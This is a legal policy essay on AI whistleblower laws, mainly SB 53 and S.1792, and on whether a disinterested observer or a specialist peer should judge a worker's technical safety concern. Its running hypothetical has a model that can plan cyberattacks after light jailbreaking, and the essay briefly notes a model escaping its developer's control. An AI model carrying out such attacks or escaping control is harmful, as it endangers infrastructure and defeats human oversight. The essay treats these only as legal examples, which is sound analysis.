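# Who judges whether a technical AI safety concern was reasonable

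## What has to be judged, and who decides under current and proposed law

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing through the proper channels. A worker who is punished anyway can bring a retaliation claim, in court or before a government agency, and seek compensation or the job back. Most of these laws require the worker to have had a reasonable belief, meaning one that the worker actually held and that the evidence available at the time could justify, even if it later proved false. An adjudicator (a judge, a jury or an agency official, depending on the statute) decides whether the belief meets that standard. If the worker reported a breach of a rule, the adjudicator can compare the reported conduct with the rule. But a worker at an AI company who warns that a model is dangerous may have no rule to point to, and the adjudicator then has to form some view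 on a technical question that specialists may disagree about.

In 2024 it became public that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Institute for Law & AI, 2025). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, at nearly $2 million. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They objected in part that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them did not yet break any rule.

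No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to LawAI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Workers rely on a patchwork of industry-specific statutes, state laws, and court-made doctrines whose application even a lawyer finds hard to predict. The most important of these for AI is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most leading developers are headquartered there. It is a strong law, but it covers only reports that someone has broken a law or regulation.

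Bullock and Arnold illustrate this gap with an example. In routine safety tests, an AI company finds that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round a model's refusals). The testers expect such attacks to do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that staff think are easy to bypass, and it publicly misstates the test results. An employee who knows the results reports them confidentially to a government agency.

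In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether the company had broken the law. After a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might make some broad criminal statute fit, but an employee deciding beforehand whether to speak could not count on that. They compared this uncertainty to the legal status of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether such services were legal, and by then successors using slightly different technology had raised the question again.

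A legislature that wants to protect the employee has to replace the requirement of a legal violation with some other threshold. Without one, a disgruntled employee could hand a company's technical secrets to a competitor and call it a warning, a danger that LawAI takes seriously. US drafters have mostly used a phrase from the law for federal employees, "substantial and specific danger". Deciding whether the employee could reasonably believe in such a danger takes technical judgement, which legal training doesn't help with. An adjudicator needs some grasp of what the tests measured, how much skill the jailbreak took, whether the attack plans would work against real systems and how well the safeguards would hold.

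Legislators can avoid most of the difficulty of judging reasonableness by protecting any honest concern. Illinois protects any employee who reports with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, and on that wording an honest belief is enough. The drawback is that a sincere but baseless concern gets the same protection as a careful one. Neither California's AI statute nor the main federal proposal goes that far.

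### Four separate questions

A retaliation claim over a report like the one in the example raises four questions: whether the worker believed the danger was real, whether that belief was reasonable, whether it was true, and whether the employer punished the worker for reporting the danger. People arguing about whistleblower law often confuse these questions.

An adjudicator can decide whether the worker honestly believed the concern as courts decide any dispute about a state of mind, from messages, notes, timing and the worker's answers under questioning. If the employee in the example had told a colleague that the safeguards were sound and reported the opposite a week later, the adjudicator would not need an expert to see a reason to doubt the employee's honesty.

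Whether the belief was reasonable depends on the evidence supporting it when the worker spoke. In the example, that would be the test results, the testers' interpretation of them, and perhaps the employee's attempts to get past the safeguards. Technical knowledge matters most on this question, and the choice of adjudicator probably does too.

Whether a belief was reasonable is a separate question from whether it was true. A model may turn out to be harmless even though every result the employee saw suggested otherwise, and an employee may also guess correctly without any evidence. A law based on reasonable belief protects the first employee and, strictly applied, excludes the second. The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), is worded slightly more broadly. It covers information about an actual violation as well as information about conduct that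 the worker "reasonably believes" to be one. Read literally, the bill would not require a worker who could prove the danger to also prove that the belief was well founded. Few workers would rely on this option, since proving that a model would have crippled a power grid is much harder than proving that they had good grounds for thinking so.

A worker can win on every other question and still lose on the fourth, the employer's motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after the executive objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed the executive for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which the executive denies, and that the objections played no part. An outsider cannot tell from those facts which account is right, and knowing whether the product was unsafe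 would not help.

### Who has to prove what

S.1792 takes its burdens of proof from an aviation safety statute, section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code. The worker must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the protected report was a contributing factor in the punishment. A report is a contributing factor if it played any part in the decision, however small.

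If the worker succeeds, the burden of proof moves to the employer, which can still win by showing with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing if the worker had reported nothing. That standard is well above "more likely than not" but below the criminal one. If the company in the example says it dismissed the employee for copying confidential test files, it would need strong evidence, such as records of earlier cases, that it dismisses people who copy such files and make no report.

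Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and count the contributing-factor rule as best practice. Their proposed amendments include a presumption of retaliation, which the employer could rebut, for any punishment within 90 days of the report.

These advantages for the worker apply only to the fourth question, causation. The employer has a heavy burden to prove that it would have done the same thing without the report, but it does not have to disprove the worker's belief. The worker must still show that the belief was reasonable, because otherwise there is no protected disclosure (a report for which the law forbids punishment) and the question of causation does not arise. An employer with a weak explanation for a dismissal therefore has a good reason to dispute the science instead. The easier a statute makes it for the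 worker to prove causation, the more of the dispute is likely to shift to whether the belief was reasonable.

### California's SB 53

California already has an AI-specific statute in force, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Some of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

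Gantt, a Harvard Law School student, has compared SB 53 with S.1792. By Gantt's account, SB 53 protects an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" either that the employer has violated the statute or that the employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", with that danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk".

In Gantt's summary, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it is "foreseeable and material" and the model would play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain conduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

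The running example shows how much this narrows the protection. The testers expected damage in the tens of millions of dollars, far below a billion. The employee would have to argue that crippled infrastructure could also seriously injure more than 50 people, and that they had reasonable cause to think so when they made the report. This is harder to show than reasonable cause to believe the model is dangerous, because it requires a forecast of scale, which test results of this kind seldom contain. The employee might have a better chance by reporting the company's public misstatement of the results, if that statement itself violated SB 53, because a report of a violation does not have to meet the casualty or damage thresholds.

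The statute also covers only employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", a statutory term for the gravest failures. Gantt finds it unclear who fits that description, and quotes a critic who objects that it leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and staff whose work does not directly address such incidents. An evaluator who ran the cyberattack tests would probably qualify, but an engineer on another team who read the results might not. Nearly everyone who can claim under SB 53's AI provisions will therefore be some kind of specialist, so a court will usually be judging the belief of a person with relevant training.

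A worker enforces these provisions by suing in civil court, so a California judge or jury decides. The burdens of proof follow the federal pattern. The worker must prove a contributing factor, and the employer must prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal bill is broader in almost every respect. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced S.1792 in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce, regardless of the employer's computing power or revenue. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General or Congress, or inside the company to a supervisor or anyone they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. The bill would not cover reports to journalists.

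Two kinds of report qualify. One concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The other concerns an "AI violation", which includes any violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This last category covers dangers that break no law. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that courts applying the same phrase to federal employees have not required a catastrophe. But Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of "highly speculative future harms" will probably go unprotected.

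Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill, which they describe as unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. In their view, it doubles what the worker has to establish, because the worker must show both a danger and an inadequate response by the employer. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and an employer could point to any measure it took, however cosmetic.

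The objection is sound, though it somewhat overstates the burden. The words "reasonably believes" apply to all of the reported conduct, so the worker would need reasonable grounds for thinking the response inadequate but would not have to prove that it was. Still, whether the response was adequate is a second technical question. In the running example, the company responded by adding safeguards. An adjudicator would have to decide whether the employee could reasonably think both that the model was capable of serious attacks and that the safeguards were too weak. An evaluator who has measured the model's abilities but never worked on its defences might be well placed to know the first but not the second.

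A case can fail because the law doesn't cover the worker, before anyone considers these matters. Gitau and colleagues recall that Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy protested in 2010 about the Labor Department's narrow reading of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that protects workers who report shareholder fraud. That reading had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many of them because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the listed company. S.1792 could similarly leave out researchers at independent testing organisations, who often examine frontier models before release under a partnership with the developer. They are neither employees nor contractors of the developer, so on a plain reading the bill would not protect them against it.

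### Where the federal proposals stand

S.1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced, 15 May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking entry updated on 5 June 2026, lists no later action. Its sponsors have since turned to the annual defence authorisation bill. On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, submitted amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's version of that bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those of S.1792 and thought it the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass.

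The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which left it on file for a senator to call up but did not make it part of the bill. The newest House text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026 and includes divisions on water resources, forests and "other matters" as well as the armed forces. The June filing is no evidence either way about whether the AI protections are in that text.

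A separate House effort began with a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). One of its subtitles combines transparency duties, independent verification of developers and whistleblower protections. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Democratic support. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The sponsors' summary, as reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), lists uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. It is unclear from that list whether the bill keeps the draft's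 whistleblower protections.

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse and must be reintroduced.

### A case under S.1792, step by step

S.1792 remains the most developed federal text, and under its procedure many different people might judge the same concern. Suppose it were law and the company in the running example fired the employee after learning of the report.

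The employee would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The aviation statute that supplies the procedure allows 90 days to file. S.1792 sets much longer limits for court actions, up to six years from the retaliation in some cases, but a worker can get to court only by going through the Labor Department first, so 90 days may be the effective deadline.

The department would notify the company and anyone else named in the complaint. An investigator, in practice from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, would then check whether the complaint makes a basic case and, if so, whether there is reasonable cause to believe that it has merit. The investigator would be the first official to assess the employee's technical belief, and would do so without a trial and under a 60-day statutory deadline. If the complaint looks sound, the department could order the company to take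 the employee back while the case continues.

Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the agency without a jury, would take testimony and make findings. The losing side could ask the department's Administrative Review Board to review the decision, and then petition a federal court of appeals. The court reviews the record and hears no witnesses, so the administrative law judge's findings on what the employee knew and could reasonably conclude would carry great weight.

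The bill also lets the employee sue in federal district court if the Secretary has issued no final decision within 180 days of the complaint and the employee has not caused the delay in bad faith. Either party can then demand a jury trial. The aviation statute allows 60 days for the investigation, 30 for objections and, once a hearing has ended, 120 for a final order. Those periods total 210 days, not counting the hearing, so a department that met every deadline but used all the time allowed would still miss the 180-day mark in a contested case.

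Under S.1792, the employee would effectively choose between an administrative law judge and a jury in most contested cases. The employer would have no matching right to move the case out of the agency. It also could not send the dispute to a private arbitrator, because the bill would make agreements to arbitrate before seeking relief unenforceable.

None of these people is required to know anything about AI. The U.S. Senate bill gives no role to a technical agency and does not provide for a court-appointed adviser. It acknowledges that such cases may depend on specialist knowledge only in its list of remedies. Those for a worker who wins include expert witness fees, double back pay, reinstatement and legal costs, but a worker who loses is not reimbursed for the expert.

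### Reasonable by whose standard

S.1792 defines eight terms but not "reasonably believes", which it uses three times. SB 53's operative phrase is "reasonable cause to believe", and it too does not describe the person whose reasoning is the standard. The law for federal employees uses the standard of a neutral observer who knew what the employee knew, but neither SB 53 nor S.1792 includes such a standard.

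The omission could decide the outcome of the running example. Suppose the jailbreak had worked in only a handful of several hundred attempts. A neutral reader of the test report might be reassured, but a security engineer would know that an attacker can keep trying until it works, and would consider the system open to attack. Conversely, an attack plan that looks terrifying on the page may rely on a flaw that every competent operator fixed years ago. The neutral reader would then find the employee's alarm reasonable, but the engineer would not.

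## The disinterested observer test

US law protects a government employee's warning if a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew could reasonably conclude that there was a substantial and specific danger. A disinterested observer is someone with no stake in the dispute. The law protects the warning even if the employee's managers and colleagues all disagreed with it. The test came out of a dispute about college courses on an air base.

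### Lachance v. White

John White ran the off-duty education programmes at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 the Air Force was introducing the Bright Flag Quality Education System, a set of standards for colleges that taught on its bases. The standards covered matters such as teachers' qualifications, classroom hours, libraries and the collection of statistics. At a meeting on 4 May, White argued that they were academically unsound and too burdensome, and that the Air Force had given the colleges too little notice and too little say. White also warned that colleges would pull out, leaving lower-ranking airmen with fewer courses. Within a month the Air Force had moved White to an administrative post for 120 days, at the same pay, because a supervisor had lost confidence in White's ability to support the programme.

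White claimed retaliation under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The Act protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. White alleged gross mismanagement, but the "reasonably believes" standard applies to every category, so the case is also relevant to warnings of danger.

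The claim went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency that hears federal employees' appeals, and the board ruled for White. In its view, employees could establish that a belief was reasonable by showing that they were familiar with the activity and that others in similar jobs shared the belief. White knew the programme well, and other education officers and many colleges had made similar complaints. This rule makes some sense, since people who do the same job can often judge a complaint better than an outside board.

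The government's personnel office objected that colleagues can all be wrong together, and the Federal Circuit agreed in *Lachance v. White* (1999). The board had to examine the basis of the belief for itself, asking whether a disinterested observer could reasonably see gross mismanagement in the essential facts that the employee knew or that were "readily ascertainable". Colleagues' agreement might be somewhat relevant but could not settle the matter. The court also expected the board to consider whether White and White's supporters had a personal interest. The colleges clearly did, since they would have had to pay to meet the standards.

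The Supreme Court declined the case in 2000. An administrative judge at the board then heard more evidence, applied the new test and found for White again, because management had created a substantial risk that colleges would leave. The full board reversed that decision in 2003. White finally lost more than twelve years after the meeting, when the Federal Circuit upheld the board in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004). White had known of 22 letters of complaint from thirteen institutions, but at least fifty took part in the programme, and some of the thirteen objected only to parts of it. A 1995 Air Force report had heavily criticised the programme, which had ended by 1996. But the report's author conceded that reasonable experts could disagree about the programme's merits, and the court held that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if the error is not debatable among reasonable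 people.

### What the observer knows

The 1999 opinion requires the observer to have no stake in the matter but does not specify the observer's training. When the board applied the test in 2003, it imagined a neutral person in White's position, who would have known that the Air Force had set up a team with outside education experts to develop the standards. The observer therefore knows what the employee knows but does not share the employee's loyalties or grievances.

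Only information available when the employee spoke counts. In White's case, both sides relied on reports issued after the May 1992 meeting, and the Federal Circuit held these irrelevant except where they reflected what White could have known at the time. An employer therefore cannot defeat a claim with evidence the employee could not have obtained. Employees cannot rely on what they learn afterwards either. In *Startz v. Army* (2025), the Federal Circuit disregarded material that an Army construction inspector had acquired after raising concerns with a supervisor. In the running example, neither later company tests in which the safeguards held nor a real attack a month after the report would affect whether the employee's concern was reasonable.

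The observer is also assumed to know "readily ascertainable" facts, meaning those the employee did not know but could easily have found out. In the Merit Systems Protection Board case *Emmenegger v. Department of the Interior* (2022), Eveline Emmenegger, a microbiologist at a federal fish-disease laboratory, complained that poorly maintained water tanks breached the Animal Welfare Act, which does not cover fish or amphibians. The judge held that Emmenegger could have learned this by asking a colleague or looking at the Agriculture Department's website. The observer was therefore assumed to know it, and the complaint failed.

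This part of the test could be hard on workers at AI companies, where staff can often search many internal documents and messages. The employer in the running example could argue that the employee could have learned, with one question to the security team, that the flaws the model exploited no longer existed. The employee might answer that the relevant files were restricted, or that asking would have revealed the report. A cautious worker would keep a record of what they looked for and could not get.

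### "Could" or "would"

Suppose ten reasonable, neutral people read the same test results, and three conclude that the model is dangerous. This shows that a neutral observer *could* reasonably reach that conclusion, but it is much harder to argue that a neutral observer *would*. A test that uses "could" therefore protects a worker whose interpretation is one of several reasonable ones, while a test that uses "would" comes close to requiring the most common interpretation.

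The Federal Circuit's decision in *Drake v. Agency for International Development* (2008) shows how the word "could" affects the test's outcome. Matthew Drake, an investigator, had reported seeing officials drunk on duty at embassy parties in Budapest. The administrative judge stated the test correctly but ruled against Drake because a sober but enthusiastic partygoer might have behaved in the same way. The appeals court reversed, holding that Drake only had to show that a neutral person with the same facts could reasonably think the officials were drunk, not prove that they were. By the same reasoning, a company could not defeat a concern about its model merely by offering an innocent explanation that fits the test results equally well.

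Courts have used both "could" and "would" in stating what a disinterested observer must be able to conclude. The 1999 opinion uses "could". The 2004 opinion repeats it, but its last paragraph relies on what the observer "would have concluded". Congress used "could" when it wrote the test into the statute in 2012, and the sentence is now at the end of subsection (b) in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302*. In April 2025 the Eleventh Circuit's *Daniel Lockhart v. Department of Defense* (2025) also used "could". Six months later the Federal Circuit wrote "would" in the Startz case, citing a 2020 decision that relied on one from 2000, before Congress codified the test.

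The verb did not determine the outcome of either 2025 case. Startz lacked adequate evidence of government misconduct at the time of the report, and Lockhart, an auditor, had mostly disagreed with a supervisor about how to run audits and about performance ratings. Neither decision is binding precedent, and the statute should prevail over a paraphrase of it. But the choice of verb could determine the outcome of a close technical case, so a worker's lawyer would be wise to quote the statute.

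### Why Congress adopted the test

The 2012 law greatly widened the range of protected reports. It confirmed, for example, that employees are still protected if they report to a supervisor who took part in the wrongdoing, or if someone else has already revealed the same information. *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* (2012), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, explains that courts had been narrowing the meaning of "disclosure", apparently in part to keep out ordinary workplace disputes. The committee wanted the observer test to screen out frivolous claims instead. The statute applies the test to every category of disclosure it lists, including danger to public health or safety.

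Congress also removed an obstacle that the 1999 opinion had created. The court had said that any review begins with a presumption that officials do their duty properly, which stands unless there is "irrefragable proof" (proof impossible to refute) against it. White asked the Supreme Court to overturn this. The government opposed review, arguing in its brief (Department of Justice, *White v. Lachance*) that the court had imposed no such requirement on employees. When the case returned to the board, the government argued for that requirement and lost. Under the 2012 law, "substantial evidence" is enough to rebut the presumption.

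### Who applies it

The board's administrative judges apply the test first, hearing witnesses and writing a decision without a jury. They are separate from the Labor Department's administrative law judges, who would hear claims under S.1792. An employee who loses can ask the full board and then an appeals court for review, but the court will not reweigh the evidence. The Eleventh Circuit defers to the board's findings of fact if relevant evidence makes them reasonable. In practice, one judge's view of what a neutral person could conclude may well be final.

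The *Emmenegger* decision shows how such an official handles science. The judge considered Emmenegger's seventeen claimed disclosures individually. One concerned the laboratory's chlorination system, which failed in 2017, perhaps for six months, and let untreated wastewater flow into a wetland that drains into Lake Washington. Emmenegger reported this to state and federal agencies. The judge accepted that the worry was sincere but held that a neutral observer could not share it, because the affected part of the laboratory handled only pathogens already present in local waters, and releasing untreated water did not necessarily release pathogens.

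The judge did protect warnings about the high-containment laboratory next door. A colleague and a technician had felt unwell after working there, and Emmenegger reported passing out after a day inside. The judge also protected a warning about leaks and other safety problems there, which contributed to the laboratory's closure. Emmenegger won the case overall.

The wastewater may simply have been the weaker concern, so the decision does not establish that the judge could see danger in a fainting fit but not in microbiology. It is more worrying that the judge relied for the microbiology on testimony from the centre's director and from the supervisor who had proposed Emmenegger's dismissal. Their account may have been correct, but the imagined observer has no knowledge of its own, and in this case two people with a stake in the dispute supplied much of what it was assumed to know. The judge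 also noted "no evidence" of a contaminant leak, which comes close to the demand for proof that the appeals court had rejected in Drake's case.

### The case for a neutral observer

The best argument for the test is that agreement among colleagues is poor evidence when they share a grievance or an interest. The Department of Justice compared reasonable belief with probable cause, the standard police must meet for a search. To approve a search, a court would need to know what the officers had seen, not merely that several of them thought it justified.

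At an AI company, members of a safety team may share assumptions that few outsiders accept, and members of a product team who own company stock have a reason to think its models are safe. Counting how many colleagues agree with a worker favours whichever group is larger. Under the observer test, the outcome depends on the evidence and the argument, so a single evaluator can win even if every colleague disagrees, and a whole department can lose. The board's old rule did not require colleagues to agree, but a judge used to counting supporters might easily have held a lack of them against a worker.

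The test also has the important advantage that the worker does not have to prove the danger is real, but so does any standard of reasonable belief. The claim that the test produces consistent results is weaker. In White's case, an administrative judge and the full board applied it to the same dispute and reached opposite conclusions, although they may have disagreed partly about what gross mismanagement means.

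### The problem of technical knowledge

Suppose the testers in the running example ran the model's attacks against a replica of a power company's network, and the attacks succeeded. The significance of that result depends on how closely the replica matched a real network, whether anyone was defending it, and how many hints the testers gave the model. A neutral person with no technical background would find the result alarming, but if they don't know to ask about these things, they can't tell whether it is serious or trivial, and will probably believe whichever side sounds more confident.

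Defenders of the test can reasonably reply that the observer has all the essential facts known to the employee. If the employee knew that the replica copied a real utility's network and that nobody had helped the model, the observer knows it too. Courts already consider an employee's training when it hurts the employee, and it would be odd if training could not also help. The 1999 opinion cites an earlier case in which the judges thought an examiner's experience made the claim untenable.

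A witness can give the observer knowledge that can be stated as facts, but some expertise is closer to a skill. An evaluator who has read thousands of model outputs may recognise that a refusal is superficial and will give way under pressure, without being able to list the signs. An observer given only facts would see this judgment as a hunch. One reply is that a worker who wants protection should have to put the reasons into words, with an expert witness's help if necessary, because a law protecting unexplained hunches would be hard to tell apart from one protecting any honest belief.

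Critics can also object that an observer who knows enough to interpret the replica test is no longer an ordinary neutral person. Somebody has to choose which expert's knowledge to give the observer, and many of the people who understand frontier models best work for a developer, compete with one or campaign against one.

A disinterested observer must have no stake in the outcome but can still have specialist knowledge. Congress had specialists in mind from the beginning. The 1978 Senate report on the first federal whistleblower law, which the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs quoted in 2012, listed a nuclear engineer who questions the safety of certain plants among the people the law was meant to protect. But an observer who knows as much as a nuclear engineer is very close to a specialist peer, an imagined person with the worker's own training. The test doesn't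 specify how much the observer understands, so the adjudicator has to decide, and for a warning about a frontier model that decision will often settle the case.

### How the test could reach AI companies

None of this currently binds private AI companies, because section 2302 restrains federal agency officials. S.1792 copies the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from that section, so a court applying it might adopt the observer test too. An employer could argue that Congress would have copied the test as well if it had wanted it.

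Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before introducing a bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Section 113 would protect employees and contractors of private employers who report an "AI violation". The U.S. House of Representatives draft defines that term as a violation of federal law or related rules in the development, deployment or operation of AI. It leaves out the part of S.1792's definition that covers dangers, so under the draft's definition alone, the employee in the running example would again need to point to a legal violation.

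However, the same sentence of section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct under paragraphs (8) and (9)" of section 2302(b). The list in paragraph (8) includes a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the reference brings that list into section 113, the draft protects warnings of danger, and in some respects more broadly than S.1792 does. The danger would not have to come from AI, and the worker would not have to believe that the employer had failed to respond appropriately, a requirement that Gitau and colleagues want to delete from S.1792. But the list would not include dangers to national security, which S.1792 names separately.

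A court that adopted paragraph (8) would probably adopt the observer test too. The test appears outside the paragraph, at the end of the subsection, but it states how to decide what an employee "reasonably believes", which is the paragraph's main condition.

A company could raise a serious objection that a private engineer's report may never be a disclosure "under" paragraph (8), because that paragraph concerns employees of federal agencies and applicants for jobs there. The engineer could answer that this reading makes the reference to paragraph (8) almost pointless in a section about private employers, and courts try to avoid readings that make words pointless. The company could reply that the reference still has some use, since it might protect a contractor's employee who reports that a federal department is using a model dangerously.

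The wording of the test favors the company here. The observer must be able to conclude that "the actions of the Government" are evidence of the danger. In the Startz case, the Federal Circuit added that the federal law does not cover "purely private conduct", such as misconduct by a contractor without any government action. In the running example, the danger comes from a private company's decision to release a model. A court could decide that section 113 has a different purpose and read "the employer" in place of "the Government", but it would then be changing the test it borrowed. It would also have to explain whether the rest of the list applies to private employers. If it does, federal law would protect an AI company's employee for reporting a gross waste of the company's own money.

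Some evidence suggests that the sponsors intended the broader meaning. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft as turning leading state laws against whistleblower retaliation into nationwide standards, and California's SB 53 protects reports of danger. But a general description in an information sheet would not carry much weight with a court. A worker deciding whether to report a danger that breaks no law could not safely rely on section 113 as drafted.

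Even on the broader reading, the Merit Systems Protection Board would not hear these cases, because section 113, like S.1792, sends them to the Labor Department and then possibly to a jury. The drafters could remove most of the uncertainty by naming danger in section 113 itself and writing the observer test in terms of the employer's conduct. They would also have to decide whether the observer knows anything about AI.

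## A specialist peer as the measure

The Labor Department, which would hear claims under S.1792 first, already has a test under other laws for whether a whistleblower's belief was reasonable. It compares the worker with an imagined peer who has the same training and experience, so a security engineer is compared with another security engineer. The adjudicator therefore does not have to decide how much the imagined person understands, which is the main uncertainty in the disinterested observer test. The department's best-known decision applying the peer test arose from a drug trial.

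### Sylvester v. Parexel

Parexel International tested drugs for manufacturers at a hospital in Baltimore. Theresa Neuschafer was a research nurse there, and Kathy Sylvester managed the department responsible for trial records. By their account, Neuschafer noticed in March 2006 that four charts did not show when the subjects had taken certain cognitive tests, and a colleague filled the gaps with the current time. Neuschafer and Sylvester both reported this as false data. The study's coordinator told Neuschafer it was "no big deal". Parexel dismissed both that summer, Sylvester for not being a "team player" and Neuschafer for a personality that did not fit in.

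Two employees brought retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports of corporate fraud. An administrative law judge dismissed the claims without a hearing and treated their beliefs about the link between false trial data and fraud as irrelevant. In *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), the Administrative Review Board reversed that decision and sent the case back. The board said an employee's belief must be reasonable given the knowledge available to someone in the same circumstances "with the same training and experience as the aggrieved employee".

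The board took the wording of this measure from a federal appeals court and had used a similar formula in 2000, in a case about environmental law. The U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter*, a digest of such decisions, shows that the Secretary of Labor had also applied it to employees who refused to work in conditions they thought unsafe. A warning about a dangerous model has more in common with those cases than with cases about accounting fraud.

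Two other parts of the *Sylvester* decision would help workers at AI companies. An employee can report a violation before it happens, as long as known facts make it reasonable to think that one is likely. The employee also does not have to explain in the report why the belief is reasonable. A tester could send a supervisor a two-line warning and explain the grounds for it at the hearing, provided the tester had those grounds when sending the warning.

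### How the appeals courts have received it

Federal appeals courts disagree about *Sylvester*, specifically about how closely a worker's belief must match the legal definition of fraud, according to *Reckoning Retaliation Objective Reasonableness SOX Whistleblower Cases*, a comment in a University of Chicago law journal. Their disagreement is not about the specialist peer. Securities fraud has several elements, including a material misstatement, intent to deceive and a loss to investors. The Third, Sixth and Eighth Circuits follow the board and do not require a worker's belief to match these elements. The First, Fourth, Fifth and Ninth require the worker's theory to at least approximate them, and the Second and Eleventh are somewhere in between.

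In a Sixth Circuit case, Rhinehimer, a financial adviser on disability leave, learned that a colleague had put $250,000 of a client's money into an unsuitable fund, and later another $650,000 into a riskier one. The client was in his mid-90s and showed signs of cognitive decline. Rhinehimer did not know what the colleague intended or had told the client. The court still found his suspicion of fraud reasonable, given everything he knew and his training and experience. He might well have lost in a circuit that expects grounds for each element of fraud.

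A similar dispute could arise under S.1792, which covers a danger that breaks no law only if the danger is substantial and specific and the company has failed to respond appropriately. A strict court might require a worker to have reasonable grounds for believing that each of these conditions was met, even if they could observe only one in their job. Most leading developers are in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, one of the strict courts. However, its rulings concern fraud, and it could treat danger differently.

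The board's authority has also weakened. Some appeals courts adopted its reading under a doctrine that required them to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024. The specialist peer still seems to be the standard. A few months later, in *Turin v. U.S. Dep't of Lab* (2024), the Second Circuit again described a reasonable person "with the employee's training and experience". The order sets no precedent, and Turin, a company's former general counsel, lost on a different point. The judges accepted a finding that Turin had never really believed the alleged fraud was happening, partly because Turin had been buying the company's shares at the time.

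A court interpreting S.1792 could therefore use either the disinterested observer standard, which comes from the law whose wording the bill borrows, or the specialist peer standard, which comes from the department that would hear the claims.

### A version written for AI laws

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that legislators use a specialist peer as the measure. The law would then protect a disclosure if a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the worker's position, "would believe the same". Ganz and Koch wrote the guide for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies who raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

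Their standard is "similar" expertise, while the board's is "the same" training and experience. "Similar" allows a larger group of peers, which is useful in a field where two people rarely have the same background. It also suits self-taught testers, whose skill may far exceed their formal training.

The word "would" in the guide's definition is less helpful because, as with the disinterested observer, it may exclude a worker whose concern only a minority of competent people would share. Under the Third Circuit's softer version, a peer would only have to believe that the conduct *could* amount to a violation. Legislators who use the guide's definition should probably change that word.

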